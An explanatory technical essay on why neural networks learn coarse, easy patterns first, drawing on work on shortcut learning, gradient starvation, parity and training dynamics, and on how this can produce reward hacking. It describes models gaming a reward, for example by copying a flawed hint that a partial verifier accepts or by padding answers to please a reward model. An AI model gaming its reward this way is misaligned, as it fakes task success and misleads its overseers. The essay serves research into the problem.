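# Why learners favour the coarsest learnable pattern in a training signal, and when this produces reward hacking

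## The claim and the terms it needs

Reward hacking is a training failure in which the score used to train an AI system rises without the system doing the work its designers wanted. One common explanation is that a neural network tends to learn the easiest regularity in its training data first. If the score rewards an easy regularity that nobody intended, the network may stay with it.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows this in a small experiment. A language model receives six digits, each a 1 or a 2, and a table that turns each digit into a pair. If the table turns 1 into 12 and 2 into 21, the input 112122 becomes 121221122121. An answer is correct only if all twelve digits are right, but the verifier, which assigns the reward automatically, checks only the last two. Every prompt also contains a hint whose last two digits are right and whose first ten contain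 at least one mistake, so copying the hint earns the same reward as solving the problem.

Of the 4,096 possible strings of twelve 1s and 2s, 1,024 end in the right pair and only one is correct, so the verifier accepts 1,023 wrong answers along with the right one. By the end of training, it accepted over 99% of the model's answers, but only about 2% were correct. The researchers created this loophole deliberately, and before the reward-based training they had shown the model examples of hint-copying alongside correct solutions. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of reward hacking can happen, but does not measure how often it happens by accident.

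A hack is an answer that the verifier accepts but that fails the task, such as a copied hint. The verifier's score is a proxy reward because it stands in for what the designers want. Working out every pair from the table is the intended pattern. Copying the hint is a spurious pattern because it earns high reward in training but isn't what the designers meant to teach.

### How training changes a model

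A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. In supervised learning the network sees inputs with labels attached, and a loss function measures how wrong its outputs are. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step the other way,

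$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Then it repeats, often many thousands of times.

The gradient is an average over training samples, and each sample contributes a small push to the parameters. If every photo of a dog is bright and every photo of a cat is dark, thousands of samples push the parameters towards using brightness, and the pushes add up. Where samples disagree, the pushes mostly cancel. A pattern's per-sample signal is the average push that one sample gives towards using that pattern.

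The pushes also change during training. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, a sample pushes on the network's output in proportion to the probability the network gives to wrong answers. With two classes, a sample that the network gets right with 99% confidence pushes a fiftieth as hard as it did when the network gave each class a probability of 50%.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and gets a number back, instead of a label to imitate. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for getting a mug to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. With a language model, the training program samples several responses to one prompt, scores them, and subtracts the group's average from each score to get that response's advantage. A system's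 policy is its rule for choosing what to do, and a policy-gradient update changes the policy so that responses with positive advantage become more likely and those with negative advantage less likely.

Suppose that in a group of eight answers to the digit problem, the group size that Moya and colleagues used, two are correct, three copy the hint and three get the last pair wrong. The average reward is 5/8, so each of the five accepted answers has an advantage of 0.375 and each rejected one has −0.625. (GRPO, the algorithm in the experiment, also divides each advantage by the spread of the group's rewards, which rescales all eight by the same factor.) A copied hint gets as much reinforcement as a correct solution, and there are more copies. If all eight answers had passed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group, whether they were solutions or copies.

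Geodesic's post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026) isolates this effect in a model with three possible actions. In this model, the expected push on an action is its probability times its advantage. If two actions are equally rewarded, the more probable one gets the larger push, becomes more probable still, and so gets an even larger push next time. Geodesic notes that this does not prove large language models behave the same way.

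### Four premises

Spelled out, the explanation is a chain:

1. Patterns in a training signal differ in per-sample signal.
2. A model learns the patterns with more per-sample signal earlier.
3. What the model learns earlier removes the pressure to learn the rest.
4. If the reward also pays for a coarse spurious pattern, training ends in reward hacking.

A coarse pattern is one that a model can learn from few samples, because many samples carry the same strong, easily extracted evidence for it. The four premises come from separate lines of research, and much of the evidence for the first three concerns image classifiers trained without a reward.

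The idea that patterns differ in signal comes from work on which features image classifiers use. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. Texture and shape may both identify a cat in a training set, but networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, rely mainly on texture. They might therefore misclassify a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's. Few people would deny that patterns differ in this way, but the difference is harder to measure.

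Without this measurement, the premise about order is close to a tautology. *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a theoretical paper on classifiers, says it is well known to practitioners that gradient descent favours strongly correlated, "fast-to-learn" features first. But a network learns fast-to-learn features first by definition. The premise is informative only if we can tell which patterns are coarse before watching the network learn them. Research on simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to prefer simple functions over complex ones that fit as well, needs a measure of simplicity for the same reason.

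The premise about lost pressure comes from gradient starvation, a term that first appeared in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The paper considers a class in which every example contains one feature and only some examples contain another. Neither feature occurs in the opposite class, so either one is enough to identify the class. As the network learns to classify the examples by the common feature, their gradients shrink, leaving little gradient for learning the rarer one. To test this on photographs, the researchers brightened the pictures of dogs and darkened those of cats, trained an ordinary network on them, and tested it on unaltered pictures. They reported that the brightness cue had starved the other features.

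How complete the starvation is remains disputed. The 2018 analysis concludes that the network learns the rarer feature more slowly. *Gradient Starvation* describes a lack of gradient that prevents the network from learning the remaining features at all, though its theorem covers only a simplified, linearised network with two classes and two interacting features. The difference matters when a training run can be extended, because more training would help only if the feature is merely delayed. Starvation can also be useful when the dominant feature is the right one, because it keeps the network from fitting noise.

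An easy pattern becomes a hack only when the reward is faulty, which is why the last premise begins with "if". If the verifier in the digit problem checked all twelve digits, the hint would be just as easy to copy, but copies would score below average whenever the group also contained a correct answer, and the update would then make copying less likely.

That premise comes from research on misspecified rewards, and it is too strong as worded. Pan and colleagues built flawed rewards by hand for several environments, and optimising them led to reward hacking in only five of nine settings. The model must also be able to produce the rewarded pattern. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a grader scored responses against a list of written criteria, and models quickly adopted almost every superficial bias once hacking began. The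 exception was a run where the bias called for a rigid format, which the model was much worse at producing even when asked directly.

The "proxy compression hypothesis" of Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), from the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, comes closest to stating the whole chain. Under this hypothesis, compressing a rich human goal into a single score leaves surface features such as length and deferential tone standing in for quality, and optimisation moves towards those features because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models (networks trained on human preferences to supply the reward), objects that much earlier work attributes reward hacking to simple spurious correlations, and so understates the more complex, non-linear flaws that a badly specified reward also produces.

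### A formal definition

The first formal definition of reward hacking comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected total reward that a policy $\pi$ collects under a reward function $R_1$, and $J_2(\pi)$ for the same under $R_2$. In a given environment, the two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies $\Pi$ if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

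$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Let $R_1$ be the proxy reward and $R_2$ the reward that captures what the designers want. The proxy is hackable if moving from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the score under $R_1$ but lowers it under $R_2$. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, by 1 to 0, while the owner prefers the other two rooms by 2 to 1. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because no choice of rooms scores strictly higher than another on the proxy while being strictly worse for the owner.

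That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic six days in ten, and does nothing else, averages 0.6 both on the attic-and-bedroom proxy and for the owner. One that cleans the attic five days in ten and the kitchen every day averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 for the owner. The first robot therefore scores higher on the proxy, although the second is better for the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for finite environments. If the set of policies includes every small adjustment of some policy's action probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

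Language models choose their responses at random, so the definition, read naturally, makes almost any imperfect proxy for their behaviour hackable. It is therefore a poor forecast of whether hacking will happen, and Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A proxy counts as hackable under their definition if a bad pair of policies exists, even if no training run would ever visit that pair. They remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They suggest that later work weigh each pair by the chance of meeting it during optimisation. The premises about coarse patterns amount to a guess about that chance, namely that training should run into the easy hacks first.

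Moya and colleagues apply the definition to a verifier by taking the probability of acceptance as the proxy reward and the probability of a correct answer as the true reward. A training run shows reward hacking if acceptance rises and correctness falls between an earlier and a later moment. Ordinary usage is a little wider. Most people would also call it a hack if a model that could never do the digit problem learned to copy the hint, even though its correctness would not fall. Wang and colleagues allow for this by speaking of a model "degrading or bypassing" the intended objective. In the wider sense, reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while performance on the intended task falls or stays poor.

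### Shortcut learning, goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking

In two other failures, a model also learns the wrong pattern, and writers often group them with reward hacking. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the "synonymous or closely related" names for reward hacking. The three differ in what is wrong with the training signal, and therefore in how to repair it.

In shortcut learning, the training labels are correct, but the model predicts them from the wrong feature. The network that told dogs from cats by brightness classified its training pictures correctly and began making mistakes when the brightness cue was gone.

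Goal misgeneralisation is the counterpart in reinforcement learning. The reward is right, but the agent learns a different goal that also happened to earn it. The usual example is CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs an obstacle course to reach a coin. The post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* recounts an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which the coin always lay at the far end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved it to a random position, the agent ran to the end without trying to pick it up. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the same agent as a famous case of a model producing "the right outputs for the wrong reasons".

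In reward hacking, the outputs are already wrong during training but are rewarded anyway. Dharna and colleagues imagine a household robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and could earn that reward by hiding things in the wrong cupboards. Anyone who opened a cupboard during training would find the fault. A verifier that checked all twelve digits would remove the reward for copying a bad hint. A better reward would not help the CoinRun agent, because its reward was already correct. It needed training levels with the coin in other places.

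Shortcut learning in one model can also lead to reward hacking in another. Suppose a reward model learns from human ratings to score long answers highly, whatever they contain. If a language model then pads its answers to raise that score, it is hacking its reward by exploiting the same spurious pattern that the reward model learned.

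## What makes a pattern coarse

In the digit problem, copying the hint and working out all six pairs both earn the reward every time, so if a model learns to copy first, the reason can't be that copying is rewarded more often. The word "coarse" covers at least four properties that might explain why a model learns one pattern before another: how often the pattern is right, how easily a network can extract it, how complicated the rule is, and how hard the average training sample pushes the model towards it. These properties tend to go together in everyday examples, but they sometimes rank patterns differently.

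### Four properties

Predictivity needs no network at all. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let $z$ be the value of a pattern on one sample, positive when the pattern points to $+1$ and negative when it points to $-1$. Hermann and colleagues define the pattern's predictivity as

$$\rho = \Pr\big(y = \operatorname{sign}(z)\big),$$

which is the share of samples on which the pattern gives the right label. With a reward instead of labels, the counterpart is the share of responses following the pattern that earn the reward.

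Availability depends on the network as well as the data. To control it, Hermann and colleagues made artificial inputs by adding two features together:

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c.$$

The subscript $s$ marks a shortcut and $c$ the core feature. Each $w$ is a fixed random direction in a 100-dimensional input, and each $\alpha$ sets how strongly its feature appears in that input. Other runs made a feature harder to extract by passing it through layers of a random network, which a model would have to undo. In real data $\alpha$ is unknown, so researchers use a probe. They freeze a network, record its internal activations on many inputs, and train a small classifier to predict the pattern from those activations. Higher probe accuracy indicates a more available pattern.

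One measure of a rule's complexity is its description length, the number of bits it takes to write the rule down. Picking one rule out of $N$ equally plausible ones takes $\log_2 N$ bits. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argued that earlier work left simplicity vague, and proposed measuring it by the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that gets the best possible accuracy out of a feature. One piece is enough if every positive example lies to the right of zero and every negative one to the left, but the boundary needs four if the two classes alternate in five bands along a line.

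Complexity is also relative. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) used handwritten digits as the simple feature when pairing them with photographs of animals and vehicles, and as the complex feature when pairing them with black squares that had one white corner. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) define a network as having simplicity bias if, after training, its output depends on only a few directions in the input, although the remaining directions would also have allowed accurate classification. This definition helps diagnose a trained network, but it doesn't rank patterns before training.

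Per-sample signal combines the data with the gradient. Take a linear model $f(x) = \theta \cdot x$ that starts at $\theta = 0$ and trains on cross-entropy. One sample then pushes $\theta$ in proportion to $\tfrac12 y x$. If the directions $w$ are perpendicular, the average push along the direction of pattern $i$ is

$$g_i = \tfrac12\,\alpha_i\,\mathbb{E}[\,y z_i\,].$$

The factor of one half is the same for every pattern, so the comparison between patterns depends on the feature's size, $\alpha_i$, times its correlation with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y z_i]$. In a deeper network, the relevant size is the one in the network's internal representation, which may differ a lot from the size in the raw input.

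### Loud features and rare rules

Suppose one feature has size 1 and predicts the label correctly 90% of the time. Its correlation with the label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so its signal (size times correlation) is 0.8. A second feature has size 0.1 and is always right, so its signal is only 0.1. The first training update therefore favours the less accurate feature by eight to one.

Frequency also matters, because even a simple and reliable pattern isn't coarse if few samples carry it. Suppose a mail filter is learning to spot complaints, and the word "refund" always marks one but occurs in only one email out of a hundred. The other 99 emails contribute nothing to this rule, so its signal is 0.01. A vague cue such as the length of the email, which applies to every email and is right 60% of the time, has a signal of 0.2 at the same loudness.

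Hermann and colleagues tested what happens when loudness and reliability conflict. They generated training sets of 3,200 samples, fixed the core feature's predictivity at 90%, and varied how loud and how predictive the shortcut was. Each feature carried some evidence of its own, so even an ideal classifier would use both. The researchers therefore defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's.

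When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when that feature was right less often. In one setting, where deeper networks showed more bias, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. The drop from 90% to 85% reduces the shortcut's correlation with the label by only a fifth in this data, so by the formula above the shortcut still has about 52 times the core feature's signal.

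The same thing happened with pictures. Each image showed a large circle and a smaller square, whose colours carried the two features. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied on the larger shape more than its predictiveness justified, even when that shape was the less predictive one. In photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, enlarging the bird or removing patches of the background made networks rely more on the bird. Predictiveness can't explain this change, because the background remained exactly as predictive as before.

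Signal doesn't settle everything, though. Linear models showed little shortcut bias in these experiments, although a loud feature pushes on them harder too. A linear model that trains for long enough on squared error can make up for a faint feature by giving it a larger weight. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer were clearly biased. For very wide two-layer networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), Hermann and colleagues derived which of two features the network is more sensitive to. It depends on the sign of

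$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the loudness of feature $i$ and $\mu_i$ is its average value in the positive class. In their data $\mu_i$ equals $\mathbb{E}[y z_i]$, so $a_i\mu_i$ is the per-sample signal. The derivation replaces the network's true kernel (the function that governs how very wide networks learn) with a quadratic approximation, and the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure. It predicts the direction of the bias, then, but says little about its size.

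They also object that feature "strength" in *Gradient Starvation* mixes predictivity with availability. Per-sample signal is defined to combine the two because the gradient depends on their product. The distinction still matters for changing what a network learns, because adding counterexamples lowers a shortcut's predictivity, while making the shortcut smaller in the image lowers its availability.

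### Parity, where a short rule has almost no signal

Patterns in a training signal differ in per-sample signal (Premise 1). The hardest case is a short rule that is never wrong but gives gradient descent almost no signal to learn from.

Take a string of $n$ random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$. Choose a secret set $S$ of $k$ positions, and let the label be the product of the signs there:

$$y = \prod_{i \in S} x_i.$$

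This is the sparse parity problem. With 50 signs and three secret positions, there are 19,600 possible triples, so naming the right one takes about 14 bits. But no single sign carries any information about the label. Whatever the first secret sign is, the other two are as likely to agree as to disagree, so the label is $+1$ half the time. Knowing two of the three positions doesn't help either, because the third sign still flips the answer half the time. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) states formally that the product of the signs over any wrong set of positions has zero correlation with the label. A learner with two of the three positions right therefore gets the same feedback as one with none right.

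The difficulty is the computation needed to search for the right triple, not a lack of data. Each labelled string rules out about half of the remaining wrong triples, so a program that checked all 19,600 could usually identify the right one from a couple of dozen strings. In general, about $k \log n$ samples are enough. But with a constant level of noise, gradient descent on any architecture needs a number of computational steps that grows like $n$ to a power proportional to $k$.

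Even so, neural networks do learn small parities, and Barak and colleagues worked out where the gradient comes from. Consider a single ReLU neuron with every weight set to 1. It outputs the sum of the signs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. If training rewards the neuron for correlating with the label, the push on weight $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y\,x_i\,\mathbf{1}\big\{\textstyle\sum_j x_j \ge 0\big\}\Big],$$

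where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If $i$ is a secret position, $x_i$ occurs twice in $y\,x_i$ and cancels, which leaves a product of $k-1$ signs. If $i$ is any other position, $y\,x_i$ is a product of $k+1$ signs. The condition in the braces is a majority vote over all the signs, and for even $k$ and large $n$ a majority vote correlates more strongly with the smaller product. The secret positions therefore get larger pushes. With five signs, two of them secret, the push is 3/16 on each secret position and −1/16 on each of the others.

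The neuron's response to the whole string creates a faint correlation that the gradient can pick up, even though no single input sign correlates with the label. The definition of per-sample signal therefore has to refer to the network's representation. The gap between the pushes on secret and other positions shrinks in proportion to $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. Detecting a gap of size $\gamma$ through sampling noise takes on the order of $1/\gamma^2$ samples, which here is about $n^{k-1}$. Barak and colleagues used this to prove that a network with one hidden layer learns parity for even $k$ if it starts from suitable weights and trains on batches of roughly $n^k$ samples.

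Their experiments succeeded under looser conditions, even with batches of one. They trained 15 network configurations on strings of 10, 20 or 30 signs with two, three or four secret positions. Every combination had at least one learning rate at which at least 5 of the 25 trials reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. Accuracy typically stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly.

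The networks do not appear to have found the answer by chance. Random guessing is most likely to succeed on the first try, but a million runs produced no such early successes. Runs that started from the same weights but drew different samples also had similar learning curves, and the weights moved steadily towards the solution while loss and accuracy stayed flat.

Networks can therefore learn parity with enough training, but the amount they need grows quickly with each additional secret position. A flat learning curve is also poor evidence that a network can't learn a pattern. When Barak and colleagues reused a small fixed set of strings instead of drawing fresh ones, some networks memorised the set first and learned the rule only much later.

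The architecture can matter as much as the budget. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, studied parities of $k$ neighbouring secret positions, with $k$ growing like $\log n$. In a fully connected network, every first-layer neuron receives the whole string, and the random starting weights treat all positions alike. Ten neighbouring positions are therefore as hard to find as any other ten, and a string of 1,000 signs has about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ possible sets of ten. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that the initial gradient is so small that gradient descent gets stuck, unless the network's size grows faster than any polynomial in $n$.

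In a convolutional network, each neuron receives only a short window of neighbouring signs. The same string has about 1,000 such windows, each with 1,024 possible contents, and a convolutional network of manageable size provably learns the rule efficiently. A fully connected network can represent any function that a convolutional one can, including this solution, but training doesn't find it. Whether a pattern is coarse therefore depends on the network as well as the pattern.

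### Is the claim circular?

The premise that learners pick up coarse patterns first is true by definition if "coarse" just means "learned early", so researchers have to measure coarseness before training. All four properties allow that, at least in principle. Researchers can calculate predictivity by counting labels, and complexity from the rule if someone can write it down, which nobody can do for "looks like a cat". They can measure availability with a probe on the untrained network, and the per-sample signal with a gradient at the starting weights. Predictions based on these measurements can turn out wrong. For example, anyone who ranked patterns by description length would have wrongly expected networks to learn parity early.

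Having four measures brings back a milder version of the problem, since a researcher could see the result and then pick whichever measure fits it. The premise about order needs one measure, chosen in advance. Per-sample signal is the natural choice because it describes the gradient that changes the network. But a measurement taken at the start of training can go out of date as the representation changes. In the parity experiments, the gap between secret and other positions tended to widen during training.

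In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and probed two kinds of image classifier before any training. Colour was the easiest property to read from the untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two properties predicted the label equally well. When the properties were colour and shape, the networks came to represent colour more strongly, and when they were shape and texture, the networks came to represent shape more strongly. Both results matched the forecast from the untrained networks' ranking, but random guessing would have got both pairs right one time in four.

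In another of their experiments, closer to the parity problem, the networks could use either an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract or a harder one that required a parity-like computation. The hard feature was right 90% of the time, but the networks preferred the easy one even when it was right only 80% of the time. Here too, the preferred feature was easier to read from an untrained network.

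For language models, the relevant starting point is usually the pretrained network. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measured availability as the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the inputs. They trained a classifier to detect the feature and in effect added up its loss during training, so a feature the classifier learns quickly takes few bits.

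In a preliminary test on sequences of ten numbers, using a small network without pretraining, the spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, which took about as few bits, the network stopped relying on the 2 once counterexamples made up one in a thousand training samples. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers match, which took about a thousand times as many bits, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the samples were counterexamples. The same relationship appeared, with statistically significant correlations, in pretrained language models trained to judge whether sentences were grammatical.

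This measurement involves training a model on the feature and recording how quickly it learns, so it is less independent of the outcome than a probe on frozen, untrained weights. It still makes a new prediction about which feature the model will rely on when two are available. Probing has also drawn much criticism, and *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) warns that the usual definition can lead to paradoxical results.

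Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They rewarded GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for continuing a film review positively when the prompt contained an intended feature and negatively otherwise. In one task, the intended feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating. When trained without counterexamples, the models earned more reward on prompts where the two features disagreed if the intended feature was relatively easy to extract. In three tasks with progressively harder intended features, the models needed counterexamples in 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts before they did well on prompts with only the spurious feature.

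The results were mixed on prompts that contained only the intended feature, and the researchers discarded runs in which training did not produce a good policy on prompts with neither feature. The reward was correct throughout, so a model that followed the word "review" was misgeneralising its goal rather than hacking its reward. The experiment supports using availability to predict what a model will learn from reinforcement learning, but it doesn't test what happens when the reward favours the wrong pattern.

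## Why the pattern with the strongest signal is learned first

Premise 2 is that a model learns patterns earlier when they have more signal per sample. For a linear model trained on squared error, a short calculation shows when this is true and how "strongest signal" must be defined.

### A linear model, solved exactly

Let the model be $f(x) = \theta \cdot x$ and let the loss be half the average squared error,

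$$L(\theta) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \theta \cdot x)^2\big].$$

If the steps of gradient descent are very small, the parameters follow a smooth path called gradient flow:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = b - \Sigma\theta, \qquad b = \mathbb{E}[y x], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top].$$

Each entry of $b$ is the per-sample signal of one input, without the factor of one half that came from cross-entropy. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how large the inputs are and how they vary together. The term $-\Sigma\theta$ reduces the updates to $\theta$ as the model begins to fit the data.

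When inputs are correlated, every weight affects the gradient of the others. The equations separate along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, which are the directions $v_k$ that $\Sigma$ only stretches, each by a factor $\lambda_k$ called its eigenvalue. Let $c_k$ be the part of $\theta$ that lies along $v_k$, and let $c_k^*$ be its final value. Starting from zero,

$$\frac{dc_k}{dt} = \lambda_k\,(c_k^* - c_k), \qquad c_k(t) = c_k^*\big(1 - e^{-\lambda_k t}\big).$$

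The directions don't interact. A direction with ten times the eigenvalue reaches half of its final value in a tenth of the time.

Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the model receives two features. The coarse feature equals $3y$ on 90% of samples and $-3y$ on the rest, and the fine feature equals $y$ on every sample. The coarse feature's signal is 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4, and the fine feature's is 1. The matrix is

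$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 2.4 \\ 2.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $5 \pm \sqrt{21.76}$, or about 9.66 and 0.335. The fast direction points mostly along the coarse weight. The model covers half the distance in that direction by $t = 0.07$, but needs until $t = 2.1$ in the slow one. Putting the two directions back together gives

$$\theta_{\text{coarse}} = 0.257\,\big(e^{-0.335t} - e^{-9.66t}\big), \qquad \theta_{\text{fine}} = 1 - 0.929\,e^{-0.335t} - 0.071\,e^{-9.66t}.$$

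In the table below, a positive output means the right answer, and 1 is a perfect fit.

| Time | Coarse weight | Fine weight | Output on the 90% | Output on the 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.53 | −0.38 |
| 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.83 | −0.49 |
| 1.6 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The coarse weight peaks at about $t = 0.36$. By then the loss has fallen by three quarters, but the model gets every minority sample wrong until about $t = 1.6$. Stopping training at $t = 1$ would produce a classifier with 90% accuracy that relies mainly on the coarse feature. With more training, the model eventually uses only the fine feature.

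The minority samples cause this reversal because they keep producing large errors after the model has nearly fitted the others. If the coarse feature were right on every sample, no error would push its weight back to zero. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) predicts a similar switch from simple shortcuts to complex features as training data grows.

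The calculation also shows that the signal sets how fast a weight starts to move, while the eigenvalue sets how soon it gets close to its final value. For uncorrelated features, the eigenvalue is the feature's average squared size, regardless of how well the feature predicts the label. A large but unreliable feature therefore gets close to its modest final weight long before a small, perfectly predictive one does. In a one-layer model, predictivity affects how much the model ends up relying on an uncorrelated feature, but not how quickly it gets there. Adding a second layer makes predictivity affect the speed too.

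### Two layers and learning in stages

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations for a linear network with two layers of weights. Such a network can represent only what a single layer can, but it learns differently. They assumed uncorrelated, equally large inputs, so that $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix and a one-layer model would approach all its final weights at the same rate.

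They split the correlation between inputs and outputs into modes. A mode pairs one pattern in the inputs with one pattern in the outputs, and its strength $s$ measures how strongly the two go together. Let $a$ be the weight that carries a mode into the hidden layer and $b$ the weight that carries it out. The network's response to the mode is then $u = ab$. For suitable starting weights the modes don't interact, and

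$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab),$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. If the two weights start out equal, this becomes

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s - u).$$

The factor $u$ on the right produces the stages. Each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's weight, so when both weights are tiny, neither gets much of a push. The response grows slowly, then quickly, and levels off as it approaches $s$, which gives an S-shaped curve. It reaches the halfway point at about

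$$t_{1/2} \approx \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s}{u_0},$$

where $u_0$ is the starting value. Apart from the slowly changing logarithm, doubling the strength halves the wait.

With $\tau = 1$ and both modes starting at one millionth, the value Saxe and colleagues used in their simulations, a mode of strength 2 is halfway learned at $t = 3.6$ and a mode of strength 1 at $t = 6.9$. At the stronger mode's halfway point, the weaker mode has reached only 0.14% of its final value. In a one-layer model trained on the same data, both would be halfway learned at the same time.

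With many modes of different strengths, the training error sits on a plateau, drops as the network picks up one mode, and then sits on another plateau. Each plateau lies near a saddle point, a place where the gradient vanishes although the loss still slopes down in some direction. Researchers therefore call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. For $L$ layers, as Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, summarise the theory, the equation becomes

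$$\frac{du}{dt} = L\,u^{\,2 - 2/L}\,(s - u)$$

with time rescaled. One layer gives a power of zero and no stages, and two layers give the equation above. Each further layer raises the power, which makes the initial wait longer when the starting response is small.

Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features generated from a branching tree. Linear networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves reasonably well, and so did a network with a nonlinear hidden layer. The researchers warned that the match for nonlinear networks "is likely to be problem dependent".

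*SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) proposes a more general theory of learning in stages for nonlinear networks. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, estimates each gradient from a small batch of samples.) The training time needed to learn a function depends on its "leap", roughly the largest number of new inputs that the network has to combine at once. The parity of three secret signs has a leap of 3. If the target also contains the first secret sign on its own and the product of the first two, the leap falls to 1, because each piece the network learns creates a gradient towards the next. For $n$ inputs, the predicted training time grows like $n$ to a power proportional to the leap. The paper conjectures this for networks in general, but proves it only for certain functions and two-layer networks, under technical assumptions about the training. If the conjecture is right, learning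 one pattern early can speed up the learning of a later one.

### Why agreement between samples matters

Similar samples tend to push the parameters in the same direction, and those pushes add up. In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee (2020) therefore proposed that training mostly makes changes that help many samples at once.

Suppose that a network could fit sample A in two equally good ways, and the same goes for sample B, but only one of these ways works for both. The combined gradient is

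$$g = g_{A} + 2\,g_{AB} + g_{B},$$

where $g_{AB}$ is the shared component, and $g_A$ and $g_B$ each help one sample only. The shared solution gets twice the push.

With many samples the difference is much larger. A small step with learning rate $\alpha$ lowers the loss by about $\alpha\|g\|^2$, where $g$ is the sum of the gradients from all $m$ samples. If those gradients are equally long, $\|g\|^2$ is $m$ times the squared length of one gradient when they point in unrelated directions, and $m^2$ times when they all point the same way. With 1,000 samples, the loss therefore falls 1,000 times as fast when the gradients point the same way as when they are unrelated.

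To test the idea, Chatterjee trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, after shuffling the labels of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images. A mislabelled 7 has little in common with other mislabelled digits, so its gradient gets little support from theirs. The network eventually reached 100% training accuracy at every noise level, but it learned the correctly labelled images sooner. It learned them about as fast as it did with no labels shuffled, and the mislabelled ones about as fast as it did with all the labels shuffled.

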